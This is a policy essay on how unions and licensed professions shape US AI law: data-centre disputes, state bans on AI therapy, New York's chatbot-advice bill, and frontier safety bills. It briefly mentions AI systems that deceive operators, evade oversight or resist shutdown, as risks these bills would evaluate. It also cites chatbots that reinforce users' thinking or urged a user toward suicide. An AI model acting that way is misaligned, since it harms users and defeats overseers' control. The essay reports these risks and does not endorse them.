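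AI safety groups have also supported unions. In spring 2026 more than 40 organisations sent Congress a letter about AI at work, reproduced in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signers included the AFL-CIO, the teachers and the Writers Guild of America West, as well as two groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. The letter covered surveillance, discrimination, privacy and the economic stability of working families. It also opposed broad preemption of state laws, an aim that unions and safety groups share.

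The allies cooperate less smoothly outside their joint letters. Merchant said that Senator Bernie Sanders's talk of human extinction was "alienating" to some people on the labour left, who suspect that the industry exaggerates what AI can do. At a protest in Britain that February, organised by a safety group and a left-wing group, a programmer worried about extinction disliked what he called a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. In Democratic primaries, AI-risk groups and Sanders's supporters have sometimes backed rival candidates.

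### Data centres

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill on 25 March 2026 to halt construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. The pause would last until the country had safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). The bill offers something to each part of a possible coalition. People living near proposed sites would get an immediate reprieve. Unions and safety campaigners would get leverage, because the industry could not build again until Congress passed AI laws.

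The bill would also stop construction work that union members are doing now. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. Yet leaders there made clear that they did not support the moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. In October Shuler said that data centres "will be built". Six months earlier she had stood beside Sanders to "sound the alarms on AI", Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports.

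Construction spending explains much of this. According to Mills Rodrigo, private spending on non-residential building, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July, data centres accounted for all the growth in non-residential spending. An electricians' local in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

Building unions have lobbied hard to protect this work. They opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and proposed standards in Illinois that included making data centres supply their own energy, according to Fortune (2026). In September the electricians', plumbers' and ironworkers' unions and two others joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and a data-centre operator in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*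 that the alliance plans to campaign against moratoriums in seven states. In Olson's terms, the companies are a small group that can easily pay for a campaign, and the unions add members who can persuade local officials that data centres can be built responsibly.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to CNBC figures reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The results could encourage anyone hoping for a mass movement against AI, and Mills Rodrigo argues that organised labour is failing to take advantage.

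Opponents of data centres mostly give reasons that concern the buildings themselves. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), Capital B lists utility bills, water use and air pollution. In 2025, more than a hundred people spoke against a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. Understanding AI argues that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms, so some safety campaigners in the coalition believe its most popular argument is wrong. Understanding AI also points out that factories making servers for data centres meet almost no opposition. People who wanted to stop AI from taking jobs would have as much reason to oppose those factories.

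Polls on what might change opponents' minds suggest the same. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens when companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Neither promise would reassure someone worried that AI would replace her. Polling by the American Infrastructure Alliance found that 67% of people in Ohio viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably, and that the numbers flipped when companies also promised jobs and tax revenue. The Alliance has an interest in that result, and the promised jobs are local.

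Ballots do not show why people voted as they did, and some voters surely had AI itself in mind. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October, and fear for jobs may have contributed. But once a town wins its vote, it can leave the campaign, and the developer can build the same data centre in the next county.

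### Whether unions follow their members' exposure

If felt exposure drove union politics, unions whose members AI could replace would want limits on it, and unions with little at stake would keep quiet. The sharpest public disagreement fits this idea. In August, an official of the electricians' northern Virginia local urged the public to support data centres. In September, Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union, replied that labour should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) also describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides.

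| Union | What AI means for its members | What its leaders want |
|---|---|---|
| Office and Professional Employees | Software can do much of their desk work | A united stand against data centres |
| Teamsters | Driverless vehicles could replace them | A human operator in autonomous vehicles |
| American Federation of Teachers | Help with some tasks, little risk of replacement | Training, safety rules and compensation, but no national moratorium |
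| Electrical workers | Little risk of replacement, and a construction boom | More data centres and no moratoriums |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Little risk of replacement, and no construction work | Rejection of a bill to speed up data-centre building |

Flight attendants are a better test of what unexposed unions do than electricians, who gain from AI by building data centres. Cabin crew do not build data centres, and a language model cannot do physical work such as evacuating an aircraft. Yet on 1 December 2026 the flight attendants' union president, Sara Nelson, asked members of the House to vote against the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits for large projects and which the building trades support. In her letter, reproduced in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), Nelson wrote that voters distrust AI companies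 and that local people should have a say in what companies build near them.

The West Coast dockworkers' union had written the day before, raising objections about environmental review, public land and rivers but not mentioning its members' jobs. Several public-employee unions also opposed the bill, but Johnson says it threatens tens of thousands of federal jobs, which gives them a direct interest unrelated to AI.

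Unions with a lot to gain or lose mostly take the side their interests would predict. Unions with little at stake may still take a position, and their reasons resemble sociotropic concern for society as a whole more than self-interest. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a handful of unions that chose to speak, and from their leaders' statements rather than their members' views.

The AFL-CIO answers to all its member unions, so it cannot base its agenda on any one union's exposure to AI. This is probably why it mainly proposes rules on how AI is used. Requiring human review helps office workers and does not hurt electricians, whereas a pause in data center construction would take away electricians' work. Some member unions would object to any rule on frontier AI that slowed construction for the same reason.

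## Licensed professions and limits on AI advice

State law already forbids anyone without a licence to do the work of doctors, lawyers and therapists. Their associations can ask legislators to clarify that the ban also covers software, and at least seven states agreed to do so for therapy between the summers of 2025 and 2026. This is a smaller request than a new rule on AI, such as one on driverless trucks, which a union has to win from an employer or a legislature.

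### What a licence reserves

About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, twice the share who belong to a union. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, distinguish licensing from two less strict forms of regulation. Under licensing, nobody may do the work without a state credential, which usually requires passing an exam. Under certification, anyone may do the work but only qualified people may use the title. Under registration, practitioners only have to notify the state.

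An AI law modelled on licensing stops a chatbot from giving a certain kind of advice, while one modelled on certification allows the advice as long as the chatbot does not pose as a doctor or a lawyer.

Neither helps Ruth, whose job as a claims examiner requires no licence in this example. If her state required a licensed physician to approve every refusal of a medical claim, that rule would reserve part of her current work for physicians.

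### Protecting the public or the profession

One argument for licensing is that it protects the public. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's skill before the operation, and by the time the result is clear it may be too late to choose another surgeon. A licence guarantees a minimum level of competence.

The other explanation for licensing is that it protects people who already have licences. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries and occupations seek regulation because it keeps competitors away. Years of required training make a profession more expensive to enter, so fewer people practise it and each can charge more.

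An invented example shows why a profession might succeed in getting AI advice banned. Suppose the advice costs the profession's 100,000 members $5,000 each a year in lost fees. A ban would restore their income, but it would cost 250 million adults an average of $2 a year, because some of them would have to pay for advice that had been nearly free. Each group has $500 million a year at stake. If every member gave the professional association an extra $100, or 2% of her yearly loss, it would have $10 million for lobbying. Hardly any adult would spend ten minutes reading a bill to save $2.

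Carollo and colleagues model this imbalance with a politician who cares about contributions from organised groups and, with weight ψ, about everyone's welfare. In equilibrium, the politician gives a weight of ψ to each dollar gained or lost by an unorganised person and 1 + ψ to each dollar gained or lost by a member of an organised group. If ψ is 1, the profession's $500 million counts double, and the ban passes as long as it costs the public less than $1 billion, or $4 per adult. If ψ is 4, the ban passes only if it costs less than $625 million, or $2.50 per adult. A politician who cares more about the public still favours the profession, but by less.

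The example leaves out AI companies, which would also lose money from a ban and are few enough to organise. It also leaves out the possibility that the advice is dangerous, in which case a ban could leave the public better off. In the model, rules that consumers value and rules that only shut out competitors both raise a profession's pay. A profession's gain from a rule is therefore weak evidence about why its members asked for it.

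Carollo and colleagues looked for evidence of both accounts in state and federal laws passed between 1870 and 2020 on more than 250 occupations. The public-protection account has some support. States were more likely to license work in which mistakes seriously harm customers, and they usually regulated it earlier. Over time, though, licensing spread to less risky jobs.

There is also evidence for the account based on competition. Between 1870 and 1940, states were more likely to regulate an occupation when immigrants who had arrived in the previous five years were likely to be competing in it. The estimate of competition is based on where earlier migrants from each country had settled and what jobs they had taken elsewhere, so that local politics would not distort the result. This is probably the nearest historical parallel to AI, which also brings a sudden supply of cheaper competitors.

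The researchers collected the founding dates of 411 state professional associations in nine occupations, including nursing, law, pharmacy and accountancy, and compared states that had an association with states that did not yet have one. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation in some way rose by more than 20 percentage points. The chance had not been rising faster in those states beforehand, which suggests that organising caused the change. Founding a national association had no such effect.

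However, people often start an association because they want a law. Three years after Maryland's nurses organised in 1903, they reported that state registration had been the main early work of nearly all such societies. The result is best read as the effect of organising to get a law, and a professional club with no interest in legislation might have had no effect. For example, the civil engineers' national society at first opposed licensing, and the founding of their state associations made no difference.

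Today's therapists and lawyers founded their associations long ago, so when chatbots began giving advice, these occupations already had lobbyists.

### Therapy

Illinois passed the best-documented law. In *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan's Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*, the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers describes the bill, HB 1806, as its own initiative. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025.

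Only a licensed professional may now provide or advertise therapy in Illinois. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and drafting notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions or detect emotions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each offence. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy are exempt.

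The social workers had allies with no obvious stake in therapists' incomes. NASW-IL (2025) thanked the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the state's medical society for their support. As evidence of harm, it cited a chatbot that told a journalist it was acceptable to take methamphetamine before driving a cab, and another that told a user to commit suicide. Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, also spoke of "horror stories" about people in crisis.

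Such incidents show that a chatbot can give appalling advice, but not how often it does or whether people who confide in chatbots end up worse off than similar people who get no help.

The state's licensing department announced that the law would protect patients while "also protecting the jobs" of thousands of behavioural health providers (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). In the department's fuller release, the chapter's lobbyist, Kyle Hillman, called the law a win for "both public protection and professional integrity" (IDFPR, 2025).

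One clause of the law fits the wording test for Yandle's bootleggers. The chapter told its members that the law also stops unlicensed people from offering therapy under another name, such as coaching. There may be good reasons to restrict life coaches, but stories about chatbots don't justify doing so. The clause reserves more work for licence-holders by restricting their human competitors.

In the same year, Nevada passed a law forbidding AI systems designed to provide services that amount to professional mental health care, according to *Should NH restrict the use of AI in mental health practice?*, an article from the New Hampshire voter-information group Citizens Count.

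*New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), a blog post from the law firm Holland & Knight, cites a February 2025 New York Times report that the American Psychological Association had warned the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, about chatbots posing as therapists. The association feared that these chatbots, built to reinforce a user's thinking instead of challenging it, could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. The warning is stronger than an anecdote because it includes a mechanism, but that mechanism would be just as dangerous in a chatbot that never mentions therapy.

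Five more states passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots in the first half of 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026).

| State | Enacted | What the law forbids | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1 April | AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals | Certification |
| Maine | 13 April | AI therapy without a licensed professional, as an unfair trade practice | Licensing |
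| Colorado | 3 June | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by licensed therapists | Licensing |
| Vermont | 17 June | AI systems that deliver mental health services independently | Licensing |
| Rhode Island | 22 June | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and advertising it | Licensing |

Idaho passed a law like Tennessee's in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Utah took a looser approach and allows mental health chatbots that disclose what they are.

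The record of who lobbied is less complete for these states, but social workers appear in it repeatedly. Lynn Courier, who directs the NASW chapters in both Vermont and New Hampshire, testified before a Vermont House committee, according to hearing transcripts published by Golden Dome VT (2026). Courier also spoke in favour of New Hampshire's bill. For a similar bill in Maryland, the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists the state's social workers as favourable, and the technology trade group TechNet, the hospital association, Johns Hopkins and the state health department as unfavourable.

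Legislators' stated reasons concern quality of care. The stated purpose of Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026) is to keep therapeutic judgement with qualified professionals while allowing AI to do administrative work. In Rhode Island Legislature's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), the sponsors warned of potential harm from systems that often fall short of professional standards.

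These successes are not typical of AI bills. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 bills on AI in health care introduced in the first half of the year, and governors had signed 29 of them. In therapy, the possible harm is frightening, the profession is organised and practitioners already need a licence, but the cases so far are not enough to tell which of these factors mattered most.

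### New York's bill for many professions

When State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced New York's S7263 in April 2025, it covered more than a dozen licensed professions, including medicine, law, engineering, architecture and veterinary medicine. The original text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025), would have barred a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime or an unlawful practice of law if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill changed substantially in May 2026, and the current version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), is much narrower.

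| | Text of April 2025 | Text of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company running a chatbot must not do | Let it give advice reserved for licence-holders | Knowingly let it impersonate a licence-holder |
| Who can enforce the rule | Anyone harmed, by suing for damages | The attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Does telling users that it is an AI remove liability? | No | No |
| Is the company liable if a user deliberately defeats the safeguards? | The text does not say | No |
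| Are developers liable if they only license the technology to others? | No | No |

Gonzalez's bill has changed from something like licensing to something like certification. Under its first text, a tenant could have sued over a chatbot's wrong answer about a lease even if the chatbot had said at the start that it was not a lawyer. The second text allows the chatbot to discuss the lease as long as it does not pose as a lawyer.

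A committee of the New York State Bar Association gave the bill qualified support in its *Memorandum in Support* (January 2026), noting that it did not speak for the whole association. The committee worried that chatbots could mislead and harm people, but it thought the bill covered too many professions at once. It urged the legislature to begin where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and pointed out that other states had started with mental health. A profession intent on shutting out competitors probably wouldn't ask for a slower start, although law could well be among the first fields covered under the committee's own criteria.

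Labour was more enthusiastic. According to Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, Mario Cilento, president of the state AFL-CIO, backed the package of AI bills that included S7263, saying AI does not replace human judgement or jobs. A co-sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, said AI could eliminate whole job sectors overnight.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, treats these remarks as signs of protectionism. It quotes Gonzalez describing the package as a way to protect the workforce from companies' use of AI. But that remark was about all seven bills in the package and seems to refer to employees in general. Gonzalez presented S7263 itself as protection for the public. The evidence of harm offered for the bill was the psychologists' warning to the Federal Trade Commission, which supports a rule on therapy but is not relevant to engineers or vets.

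The bill's opponents were mostly business groups, unlike in Stigler's account, where a profession faces scattered consumers. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, objected in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) that the bill could stop a chatbot from explaining a lab result or summarising a lease clause, and it also opposed private lawsuits. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, the Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, asked the sponsors to forbid only impersonation, exempt AI that professionals use in their own work, and protect companies that honestly disclose that users are talking to an AI.

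Four weeks after the Business Council's memo of 28 April, the new text limited the ban to impersonation and dropped the private lawsuits, but did not add the exemption for professionals or the protection for honest disclosure. The bar committee got less of what it wanted. The list of professions is as long as before, and the bill still requires companies to print the AI notice as large as the largest text on the website, a rule the committee had called impracticable.

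Business groups therefore got more of what they wanted than the lawyers did, but that does not prove they caused the change. The Business Council itself acknowledged that the sponsor had already said publicly that impersonation was the target. Other critics had made the same point, including the lawyer Oliver Roberts in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). Gonzalez may have decided that the text went further than intended.

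The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that in March 2026 it reached the last stage before a Senate vote, and that the Senate sent it back to the Rules Committee on 5 June, the last action listed. The Assembly's version reached the floor calendar on 1 June. If neither chamber acts before the 2025–26 session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### A profession divided in New Hampshire

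Senator Howard Pearl, a Republican, introduced New Hampshire's SB 640 to limit AI in services that require a licence, especially mental health care. The bill failed, and licensed professionals disagreed about it. Citizens Count reports that social workers and family therapists supported it at the first hearing, in January 2026. Courier cited lawsuits against AI companies and the case of a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot explained how to tie a noose.

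The state's psychological association opposed the first draft of the bill. Its president, James Bomersbach, feared that it would outlaw apps that federal regulators had already approved. The draft also made therapists fully responsible for all use of patients' data, a duty they could not meet if an outside company held some of it. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who studies AI psychotherapy, said that nearly half of the state's clinicians had waiting lists, and that the bill's review requirements would make tested tools impractical when people most needed them. Jacobson's own field of research is at stake, but his argument is serious, because people who would wait months to see a therapist may have no alternative to a chatbot.

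The Senate then rewrote the bill to let licensed therapists use AI tools that federal regulators had authorised or that met federal privacy law, and passed it on 12 March. The bill, reproduced in NH Liberty Alliance's *SB640 (2026) Detail* (2026), would have fined unlicensed practice $10,000 per violation and set up a nine-member commission to study the law's effects. The commission would have had five legislators and one member each from the social workers, the family therapists, the psychologists and the association of community mental health providers, with no seat for patients.

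The state's main group for patients and families had not asked for the law either. In *NAMI NH testimony on SB 640*, Stevens (2026) told the House committee that the National Alliance on Mental Illness in New Hampshire had no position on AI's role because experts had yet to assess its effects fully. Professionals were making the moral argument mostly on patients' behalf, unlike in the claims-review example, where patients' groups were the Baptists.

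Opposition had broadened by the time the House took up the bill. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth trade group, sent a letter of concern. *SB640* (2026), a tracker run by the advocacy group NH Cornerstone, shows 8 submissions in support and 11 against. Deborah Warner asked the committee to hold the bill for further study, arguing that it would burden clinicians while leaving general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude alone. Warner cited OpenAI's figures for 2025, according to which about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had expressed suicidal plans or intent. If the bill was meant to protect people in crisis, it would have missed the products they mostly talk to.

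The committee voted 11–1 against SB 640, and the full House killed it on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026). The votes do not show which objection led to the bill's defeat. Some libertarian members had promised to oppose it before receiving any of this testimony.

### Titles in California, waivers in Utah and discipline in Korea

California's AB 489, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, forbids AI products from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. The state's medical association and the Service Employees International Union sponsored it together. Doctors and hospital workers often disagree about who may do what in a hospital, but neither group loses anything from a ban on presenting software as a nurse. The law targets deception, which is easier to establish than bad advice because nobody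 has to show that the advice was wrong.

Utah, by contrast, announced a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. A state office for AI policy can suspend licensing rules for approved trials, so the company did not need a new law. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' lobby, warned that leaving physicians out could endanger patients. Doctronic's evidence of safety came from its own comparison, in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99% of 500 urgent-care cases, a different task from renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

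In South Korea, a profession used its own disciplinary power to restrict AI advice, without having to lobby. The law firm Daeryook & Aju launched a free legal chatbot in March 2024. The Korean Bar Association, which every practising lawyer must join and which can discipline its members, opened proceedings against the firm, and the firm withdrew the chatbot that October. The complaint was about professional rules, including the ban on non-lawyers doing legal work. An association with this power can act faster than a legislature, but only against its own members, so it could not discipline a foreign AI company whose chatbot answers the same questions.

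### How these rules reach frontier developers

A general-purpose model will discuss a rash, a lease, a cracked beam or a bereavement. Rules written for medicine, law, engineering and counseling can therefore apply to it, even if its developer never thought of it as a medical or legal product.

Whether the limits apply depends on who runs the chatbot. New York's bill covers any company that "owns, operates or deploys" one, and exempts developers that only license their technology to an operator. If a clinic builds a booking assistant on an OpenAI model, the clinic is liable, but when OpenAI runs ChatGPT for the public, OpenAI is the operator. Reason accordingly lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies the bill would affect. Roberts's article is therefore only partly right that the bill exempts the makers of ChatGPT.

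The therapy laws are less clear on this point. Nevada's law concerns systems *designed* to provide professional care, which a general chatbot arguably is not. The Illinois chapter of NASW reads that state's law as covering chatbots that interact with users therapeutically by offering "diagnosis, advice, or emotional support". Read broadly, that description would include any chatbot that comforts a user after a divorce, but a narrow reading would include only products marketed as therapy, and people in crisis would go on confiding in general chatbots.

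A ban on claiming a licence is easy to obey, since a developer can train a frontier model never to call itself a doctor, but role-play complicates this. If a user asks for a story with a doctor in it, the chatbot will speak as one, and a court might have to decide whether the user was evading the safeguards. A ban on the advice itself would be much more expensive, because the developer would have to work out where information ends and professional practice begins for every profession in every state that passed such a law. Roberts expects companies to switch off useful features instead, and thinks that people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose most.

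Even the strictest of these laws would not require developers to test for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or would resist being shut down. The duties depend on whose work the software does and what it claims to be, and hardly at all on how capable it is. The Tennessee and California laws bar even an old, weak model from posing as a licensed psychologist but allow a far more capable one that does not.

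## How occupational groups affect frontier AI bills

Few occupations benefit directly from rules requiring AI developers to test their most capable models. Unions and other occupational lobbies have still helped decide the outcome of several bills containing such rules, mostly because those bills also settled an issue the unions cared about more.

### An actors' union and California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, one of the first bills anywhere to impose safety duties on frontier developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the models down, hire outside auditors, and protect employees who reported dangers.

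The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. No clause in it would have protected an actor's job, and the whistleblower clause covered people who worked for AI developers. More than a hundred entertainers also signed an open letter supporting the bill, describing it as protecting everyone rather than artists in particular. If they meant that, risk perception explains their support better than self-interest does. Olson's by-product argument explains why a union could act on such a view. SAG-AFTRA had struck over AI a year earlier, so it already had staff who followed the subject and was known to reporters, and one more letter took almost no extra effort.

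Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which SAG-AFTRA had supported, on 29 September. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Twelve days earlier he had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted for its own members, which limit the use of digital replicas of living and dead performers.

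Newsom's decisions to sign the replica bills and veto SB 1047 can be explained by the difference in opposition. Large technology companies and senior Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had lobbied against SB 1047, and the replica bills had no opponents that powerful. The replica bills may also have made the veto easier, because Newsom could refuse SB 1047 without losing the union's support, but I would not put much weight on this.

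A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but does not require outside audits. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws too. So by 2026, a federal ban on state AI laws would have removed the main US frontier rules in force.

### Musicians, governors and the 99–1 vote

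In May 2025 the House voted to ban states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as part of the budget package that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In 2024, Tennessee's musicians won a state law, the ELVIS Act, which forbids copying a person's voice with AI without permission. The proposed ban on state AI laws threatened it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected. Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, then offered her a compromise, a five-year ban that would spare state laws on people's likenesses and on children's online safety, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

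On paper, the proviso met most of the musicians' objection. Blackburn accepted it, then withdrew her support within about a day, as child-safety groups and others argued that it would let AI companies challenge the laws it was supposed to spare. She publicly cited children and privacy as much as music, and said Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own.

Unions had lobbied against the ban on state AI regulation throughout. The AFL-CIO sent its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* to House members while the ban was still in committee. In June, the AFL-CIO and 32 national labour organisations wrote to senators, listing worker surveillance, firing by algorithm, wage manipulation and deepfakes as harms that only the states were dealing with, and calling the states "our last line of defense" (AFL-CIO, 2025). The American Federation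 of Musicians signed, but so did unions with no obvious stake in voice cloning. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also written to congressional leaders against the ban.

These groups' influence is better judged by whether they could help secure the simple majority of 51 needed to remove the ban than by the final count. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban was doomed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Democrats and allied independents held 47 seats, so opponents needed four Republicans. Unions could hold the Democrats but had few ways to reach Republicans. Blackburn, the governors and the child-safety groups could reach them, and the musicians had given Blackburn a law to defend. A union representing claims examiners like Ruth would have had much less to offer, because claims examining was not part of any Republican state's identity.

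The industry tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on 20 November on behalf of 64 unions, calling the attempt "outrageous" so soon after the Senate's vote. Congressional leaders dropped the proposal. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (Demand Progress, 2026), a coalition letter about a later bill, attributes this to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public, and does not single out labour.

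### Audits in exchange for preemption

The third attempt, unlike the first two, offered states something in return for their powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would bar states from regulating the *development* of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use or deploy them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework for judging whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of property damage. The framework would also have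 to cover the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that outside auditors would examine these companies twice a year.

The draft's audit requirements went further than California's SB 53. But Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and the draft did not explain how that differed from preempting them. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

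The draft would probably leave most state workplace and licensing laws in force. Tech Times lists labour protections, civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy among the laws that states could still enforce. A law requiring a person to review Ruth's claims is a rule on use, because it governs what an insurer does with its software. The Illinois ban on AI therapy also looks like one, because it governs who may offer a service. New York's S7263 applies to whoever runs a chatbot.

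*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that AI development and use can't be cleanly separated, because the developer controls the training data and safety techniques needed to fix a biased or dangerous model. The paper comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group that campaigns for safeguards. If a state found that an insurer's software refused claims from diabetics more often than it should, the draft act would let the state fine the insurer, but the state might not be able to require the developer to test for the fault before selling the software to other insurers. A court would have to decide whether such a testing rule was "specifically regulating the development" of a model, and developers would have an incentive to sue.

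The argument is sound, but few state workplace laws place duties on developers, so the number at risk may be small. ARI also opposes preemption because it wants states to remain free to pass frontier rules. In Yandle's story, moral campaigners provide cover for people with a financial interest, whereas here a group concerned with AI safety makes its case by appealing to the interests of workers and children.

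Unions rejected the draft Great American AI Act within days, although it contained workforce programmes as well as audits. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions, Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, jointly responded "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. The coalition letter published by Demand Progress says the training money and transparency rules were worth having, but that Congress could pass them separately and should not have to "buy them" with a ban on state laws.

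*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry and civil society opposed the bill as well as labour, so unions alone did not sink it. The opposition seems to have affected the sponsors, who introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The new bill still aims for a uniform national standard, but it concentrates on the few companies that build the most advanced models, with independent audits, incident reports and duties that grow with a developer's size. Narrowing a bill to frontier developers is one way to avoid a fight with unions because it gives them less to object to, though they also have less to gain from it.

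### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S.2938, a stricter frontier bill that would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing them and could face fines of at least $1 million a day if they did not. Evaluators would assess the risk that a system could escape human control, be turned into a weapon by an enemy, or deceive its operators.

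The bill also counts labour-market harm as a risk, which frontier rules rarely do. Its definition of an adverse AI incident includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", alongside civil liberties and economic competition. It's hard to see how the clause would work, though. An evaluator can test whether a model breaks out of a locked computer, but no laboratory test can show that it will put 30,000 claims examiners out of work, because that depends on its price, insurers' plans and state law. At most, the programme could report on what models can do at work, which might help a legislator argue for a use rule or for compensation. In November 2025 Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a more direct measure, which would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department.

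Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote in September 2026. Their letter cited swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites. Solender also attributes the push partly to a group of current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees who had just gone public with warnings of existential risk. Those employees are an occupational group in a loose sense, and probably the one with the most visible effect on frontier bills that autumn. They had no union or professional association and were not asking anyone to protect their jobs. Their influence came from their knowledge of the technology, which few other workers have.

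It was not enough, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Other senators were negotiating a separate bill, which Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected within a week or so. That draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection stopped another AI safety bill, from Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

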